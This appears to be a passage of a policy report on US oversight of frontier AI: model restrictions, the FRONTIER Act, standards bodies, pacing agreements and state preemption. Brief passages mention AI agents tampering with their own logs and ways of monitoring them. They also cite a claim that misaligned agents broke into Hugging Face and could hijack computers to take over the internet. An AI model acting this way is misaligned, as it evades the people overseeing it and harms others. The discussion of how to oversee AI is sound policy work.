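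OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to about 20 organizations. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and receiving the government's feedback. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* noted that the criteria for choosing customers were unclear. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. The company released the model to everyone on 9 July.

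Thirteen days is a short delay for a model with new hacking abilities, and the tests may have been worth the wait. A longer delay could do more harm to competition. A security start-up that wasn't among the 20 had to wait while a competitor on the list could already build with the model. Officials who choose a developer's first customers therefore have some influence over those customers' markets.

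### Was any of this voluntary?

Ball argued in *What Should Be Done*, a late-June essay in Hyperdimensional, that the executive order had in effect created a licensing system. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. He expected officials to refuse every developer because they would have no basis for approving a model without a standard. He also doubted that the eventual standard would be public, because the order relied on classified testing.

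When he wrote the essay, Ball had left the White House and was due to join OpenAI, a company under restriction. He also disclosed an affiliation with Fathom, the main supporter of the licensed verifiers he recommends as an alternative. He agreed that the risks the government feared were serious and said he had warned of them from inside the administration.

The White House rejects his description. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted", that all testing and meetings are voluntary, and that companies alone decide when to release their models (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). In its fact sheet on the order, the White House also says the administration is not "picking winners and losers" (*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

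The official is right about the law in the case of GPT-5.6, since OpenAI could have refused. But OpenAI had just watched the Commerce Department take a competitor's best models off the market with a single letter, and it would have been reckless to treat a request as optional. The official's account is wrong for Fable, because the letter had legal force. Ball was too pessimistic about the outcome, since the government cleared both models within three weeks of restricting them. But it had not finished its standards, so nobody can tell what the two companies did to satisfy the officials, and that strengthens his complaint about criteria.

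His own remedy could also become a licence. He suggests that governments might require the largest laboratories to hold a private verifier's certificate "in order to participate in the AI field". Milder versions would offer certified laboratories protection from lawsuits or a preference in government purchasing. Even then, he expects big customers and insurers to avoid an uncertified laboratory. If a company can't do business without a certificate, getting one is voluntary only in name, much like complying with the request to OpenAI.

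### What the FRONTIER Act would have changed

Three weeks after the controls ended, the sponsors introduced a bill, parts of which seem to respond to them. Under the bill, any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. Nobody could enforce a restriction that bypassed this procedure, and the developer could go straight to court.

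However, whether the clause applies depends on the reason for the restriction. The June letter relied on the danger that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. If the department gave the same reason again, the developer would have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Congress could prevent this by allowing export controls on frontier models only through a published rule that covers every model with the same abilities. Mayer Brown points to an existing category of export controls that the department could use for this.

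Informal requests would be harder to prevent. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include the request to OpenAI, but a company hoping for a quick clearance is unlikely to sue the officials who grant it.

The formal procedure might also have been slower. Anthropic got its models back after 18 days, while the bill gives the Secretary up to 30 days just to decide after a hearing request. The company would have gained the right to see the evidence, which it says it never received in writing. It would also have had a good argument that a jailbreak of this kind did not threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in property.

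Rep. Lieu's office cites the June restrictions as one reason for the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu wants the government to have clear authority and a clear process for shutting down dangerous systems. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Keeping a power to stop from becoming a power to choose

Developers need to know in advance which test result would get a model stopped. The government can publish that threshold, such as "breaks into three of ten defended networks without human help", and still keep its test questions secret. Under the executive order, the whole test is classified, so a leading company with cleared staff and regular meetings can roughly estimate the threshold, while a newcomer may not learn it until the day it planned to launch.

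Officials should also have to treat similar models alike. Before they restrict one for a particular ability, they could run the same test on the leading alternatives. For a jailbreak, this might take a few days. If GPT-5.5 really could do what Fable did, officials would have had to restrict both, restrict neither, or explain why they treated them differently. This rule would protect companies from being singled out for punishment because they are unpopular or small.

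A law that sets a time limit should say what happens when it expires. Gottheimer's bill lets the developer release the model if the reviewers run late, which is sensible when a later order could still withdraw it. A later order wouldn't help once the developer has released open weights. Congress could let the developer offer such a model on its own servers when the deadline passes, but not release the weights for download until the reviewers finish. It could also require a judge's consent to renew an emergency order more than twice, so that no Secretary could turn a 90-day order into a permanent ban alone.

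The government should give its reasons in writing when it acts to stop a model, and publish a summary once the developer has fixed the problem. It should do the same when it asks a developer to delay or narrow a release. If officials had to publish each request within, say, 30 days, voters and competitors could see whether some companies received more requests than others.

An appeal has to come early enough to matter. A court could hear a challenge to a provisional order within two weeks, in a classified session if necessary, and the hearing officer could come from outside the Commerce Department. The model could stay off the market in the meantime, so the public would face little extra risk. The developer's maximum wait for a judge would fall from 45 days to 14.

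Competitors should have no part in the decision. According to press reports relayed by Mayer Brown, the Fable letter came after another American company warned senior officials. Engineers at a rival firm may be the first to find a real flaw, so they should be able to submit what they know, as long as the hearing officer learns who sent it and government testers reproduce the result. But competitors should not sit on the panel, see the other company's files or help set the conditions for the model's return. They should also be left off lists of trusted partners, because they would get an early look at the other company's product.

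## Who writes the standards

Keeping competitors off the panel that judges a model achieves little if those competitors wrote the standard the panel applies. An honest inspector has to fail a company that doesn't meet the standard, even if the company's own method is safer. Whoever wrote the standard has in effect decided the case in advance, without having to name the company.

A rule meant to catch AI agents that tamper with their own logs might require a developer to have a second model read each agent's written chain of thought and flag suspicious passages. An incumbent that already does this would comply at no extra cost. A newcomer that instead keeps its logs on a machine the agent can't reach would break the rule, although its method may be better. The rule could instead allow any method that stops or detects at least 190 of 200 staged attempts to alter the logs, with no more than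 one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary tasks.

Drafters can also bias a measured result. If the incumbent catches 192 staged attempts and the newcomer catches 188, only the incumbent meets a pass mark of 190, and a drafter who knows both scores could choose that mark for this reason. Drafters also select the staged attempts, and an incumbent will tend to suggest ones its engineers have already dealt with. Drafters should therefore publish their reasons for the pass mark, and people with no product in the test should choose the attempts.

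### Votes, money and appeals

The main candidates to write these standards are the companies, an industry-funded body, the evaluators, governments, and international organizations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

| Author | Who votes | Who pays | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the White House Accord | The companies, with no stated voting rule | The companies | Nobody |
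| Body proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives, with no stated voting rule | Mostly the industry | Not stated |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluation organizations | Evaluators and their donors | Nobody, but developers can ignore the standard |
| Commerce Department, under the FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary decides, after public comment | Mostly taxpayers | Those a rule harms, in federal court |
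| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, one vote each | National members, buyers of the standards and the experts' employers | National standards bodies |
| International network of government institutes | Government representatives | Governments | Nobody, but the guidance isn't binding |

The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly on standards. They know the most about frontier models and could probably agree on a text fastest, but a company outside the group has no right to see a draft or object to it. This exclusion matters little while the standards are voluntary, but much more once a legislature, an insurer or a large customer adopts them.

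Company practices can enter the law by a longer route. The Frontier Model Forum is an association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its technical report on third-party assessments (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) described how members use outside assessors. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the forum then asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to add guidance on advanced models to a planned standard for testing AI, and offered its reports as a record of current practice. NIST planned to write only the first draft, after which it would have no more influence than a typical contributor to one of the national bodies that vote at ISO and IEC.

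The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's safety framework to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry approaches, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. A description of six companies' practices could then become a requirement for a seventh. The practices may well be good, but if every current frontier developer follows a practice, it is widely accepted even if nobody has compared it with the alternatives.

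Under the bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary would have to publish a draft, take comments and defend the final rule in court if someone sued. No private standards writer has to do all of this. But the bill allows only 180 days for this rule and two others, so a new office with few experts might copy a text the industry had already written. American officials also seldom write technical standards alone. In 2024, NIST described the federal government as just one of many participants in a system that the private sector leads.

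The evaluators' standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. It does not specify how safe a model has to be, so it is unlikely to keep a new developer out of the market. But it could keep out a new evaluator that works differently, and its authors benefit when developers have to grant more access.

With international standards, a developer would not have to repeat its tests in each country. Ten governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). UK AISI, Britain's government institute for testing AI, reports that the network has completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators. No company votes on the network's work, but at ISO many of the experts who draft standards work for the companies that will use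 them. A start-up of twenty people can rarely spare an engineer for years of committee meetings.

### Hassabis's standards body

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026 by Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, is the most detailed industry proposal. It suggests a private body, under federal supervision, that would choose the benchmarks and scores that make a model "Frontier-class" and update both regularly. The body would revise its safety tests perhaps every quarter. It would at first develop these tests in consultation with the leading laboratories, and later build secret tests of its own.

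Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The standards body would then decide which models could be deployed there, and it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis doesn't say how many board seats the industry would have, who would appoint the other members, or how a developer could challenge a failed test.

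If the body raises the threshold scores as the best models improve, a small company that reaches last year's level stays exempt, even if that level was enough to help someone make a weapon. If it keeps the scores fixed, more and more small companies need approval. The body could avoid having to choose by using a rising threshold for general supervision and a fixed one for each specific danger.

The plan attracted wide support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind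 the Curtain* (2026).

Most of the criticism concerned money. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose separating three jobs that Hassabis gives to one body. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what counts as safe, the companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. Each company would also have to commit funding and access together for several years, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. The Tech Trenches newsletter essay *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* proposes public funding for the whole body, secret tests from the first day, and a public rulemaking on how the threshold changes.

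The division that Nguyen and colleagues propose seems the better use of industry money. A company that pays for a shared test network gains little influence over the pass mark. If it paid the salaries of the people who set the pass mark, they would have reason to worry about its reaction.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it and pays dues, and its board consists mainly of power company executives. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants visit each site about every two years and grade it. INPO presents the grades at a meeting of the companies' chief executives, so a poor grade is embarrassing, and it can also raise the plant's insurance premium.

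Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant runs, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. The improvement can't all be credited to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules in those years.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's peer oversight depended on the regulator. INPO had criticized the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management was at fault, and the company's two top executives left the following year.

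Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that nuclear operators cooperated because a serious accident at one plant could close them all. They also had little to lose by sharing what they knew, since most were local monopolies. In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling and noted that oil companies, unlike nuclear operators, compete with one another and guard their technology.

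AI developers resemble the oil companies in this respect. They may share the nuclear operators' fear that one company's disaster would bring severe rules for all of them, but they compete with each other for customers and staff. No American agency has power over them comparable to the NRC's power to close a nuclear plant.

The main complaint against INPO is secrecy. The public can't read its plant reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold the copies it had received. Peer inspection can also miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion.

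### Brokers under a government commission

Hassabis's own model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Nearly every firm that trades for the public must join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, must approve most of its rule changes, and can overturn its penalties.

FINRA gives small firms some protection. Member firms elect seven of its governors, and three of those seats are reserved for firms with 150 or fewer brokers. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to an internal council, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. In November 2024 an appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

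FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which lets outsiders check its work. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Around half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year. Outsiders could not do a comparable study of INPO's grades.

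Critics mostly complain that FINRA is too lenient. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, once FINRA's head of enforcement, said its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labeled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises firms in securities lawsuits, thought at least 13 deserved it. According to Tech Trenches, the law professor Andrew Tuch read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger. Nguyen and colleagues add that outside governors, even when they hold a majority, can drift toward the industry's view as their own interests change.

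FINRA's membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. Compliance costs may have contributed, but so may the financial crisis, mergers and cheap online trading.

FINRA's funding model would work differently for AI. Members paid FINRA $958.8 million in regulatory fees in 2024, an average of roughly $300,000 per firm. The largest firms pay far more, but no single small firm could do much harm by threatening to leave. If six AI companies shared the cost of a standards body equally, each would supply a sixth of its budget. The body would therefore need compulsory fees, as well as a supervising agency that understands the technology. The SEC, which the White House reportedly considered for this role, would have to hire people with that expertise.

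### Agreements to slow down

The companies could also agree on a standard for how fast they improve their models. In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the expected acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

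In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should keep training models but take time to make them safe. He wrote that AI systems were increasingly building their successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents could attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for safety researchers to learn from. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and ends with trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

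A company that slows down alone may simply lose. In this invented example, two developers choose separately, and each cell shows one developer's yearly profit:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This developer slows down | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| This developer races | $10 billion | $5 billion |

Each company earns more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and earn $5 billion each instead of the $8 billion each would earn if both slowed down. A penalty of just over $3 billion for racing would make slowing down the better choice in either case. If each could verify that the other had slowed down, a penalty of just over $2 billion would be enough. Amodei accordingly treats the evaluators as the way to verify any later agreement.

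American antitrust law may forbid such a deal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the risk depends on the design:

- If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
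- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement to pause, a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output.

The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

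*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may also deter less ambitious cooperation, such as joint safety tests and information sharing. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, offer only partial protection.

A statute that required every developer to stop at a stated threshold would largely solve the legal problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It would also bind companies that had never agreed to anything. Congress could instead exempt a narrow kind of agreement that leaves outsiders free, on conditions such as these:

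1. Members limit only their own work. They may not ask a chip maker, cloud provider or customer to refuse outsiders, which matters because Nvidia and Google sell computing to other developers.
2. The limit applies to a named activity, such as letting models train their successors without human checks, and not to prices, customers or ordinary products.
3. An auditor collects the test results and tells the other members only whether a pause applies.
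4. Any developer may join on the same terms, and members may leave if an outsider's model passes a stated level.
5. The exemption expires after a year unless the government renews it in public.

The right to leave lets members respond to a fast-moving outsider without stopping it. It also means one determined outsider could end the slowdown. An agreement that does not restrict outsiders can therefore gain time only while its members are well ahead.

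### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies doubted it was harmless. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". Sacks accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

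Several critics point to Anthropic's competitive position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic can turn a voluntary burden into an advantage if the state imposes it on competitors too. Amodei does want the state to do this, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes his view that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective method.

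A slowdown preserves the leader's advantage if it limits how fast every company can progress, but erodes it if it caps the capability any company can reach. Suppose capability has a single score, the leader is at 100, a challenger is at 80, and each would normally gain 15 points a year. If a rule limits everyone to 10 points a year, the challenger stays 20 points behind for as long as the rule lasts. If the rule instead stops everyone at 110 until safeguards improve, the leader gets there in eight months and the challenger catches up in two years.

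Even under a ceiling, the leader can keep selling its current model while a challenger without a product runs out of money. But the critics' case is much stronger against a universal speed limit than against a narrow one. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without people. Limits on that activity need not slow a challenger that improves its models in other ways. Congress could also apply the limits only to developers near the frontier.

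### One federal standard or many state ones

A federal law can also override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call *preemption*. Leading developers want this. Amodei and Hassabis prefer national rules to rules that vary by state, according to Axios.

Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Trahan names California's SB 53 among the clause's targets, along with the New York and Illinois laws, although SB 53 is already in force and the clause refers to "new" obligations.

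Supporters of preemption argue that separate state rules hurt small companies most. If complying with each state's definitions, forms and deadlines costs a developer $300,000 a year in legal work, complying in ten states costs $3 million a year, whether the developer has thirty employees or thirty thousand. Replacing those rules with a single federal rule that costs as much as one state's would save the developer $2.7 million a year.

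But the clause would help small firms less than this suggests. California and New York impose their heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so most of the savings would go to large developers. A start-up that sells hiring software built on someone else's model would still have to follow each state's rules on AI in hiring.

Opponents fear relying on a single federal office. If the Under Secretary wrote weak minimum requirements, no state could demand more in the areas the clause covers. State attorneys general who opt in could enforce the federal rules but not strengthen them. Illinois, for example, could not keep its own audit requirement in case the federal rules proved too lenient. States also try different approaches, which gives Congress some evidence about what works.

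Having many regulators doesn't guarantee independence, however. OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and a large company can afford lobbyists in every state capital. A start-up may find it easier to follow one federal rulemaking than ten state bills.

Trahan's November revision would reportedly let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal rules. That preserves state law as a backup, but it also keeps much of the compliance cost, since a developer would have to meet the strictest state's rules. Congress could reduce that cost by requiring states to accept the federal definitions, incident forms and audit reports, while letting them set tougher safety requirements. If Congress prefers full preemption, it could delay the preemption clause until the federal rules are in force, so that developers are always subject to state or federal rules.
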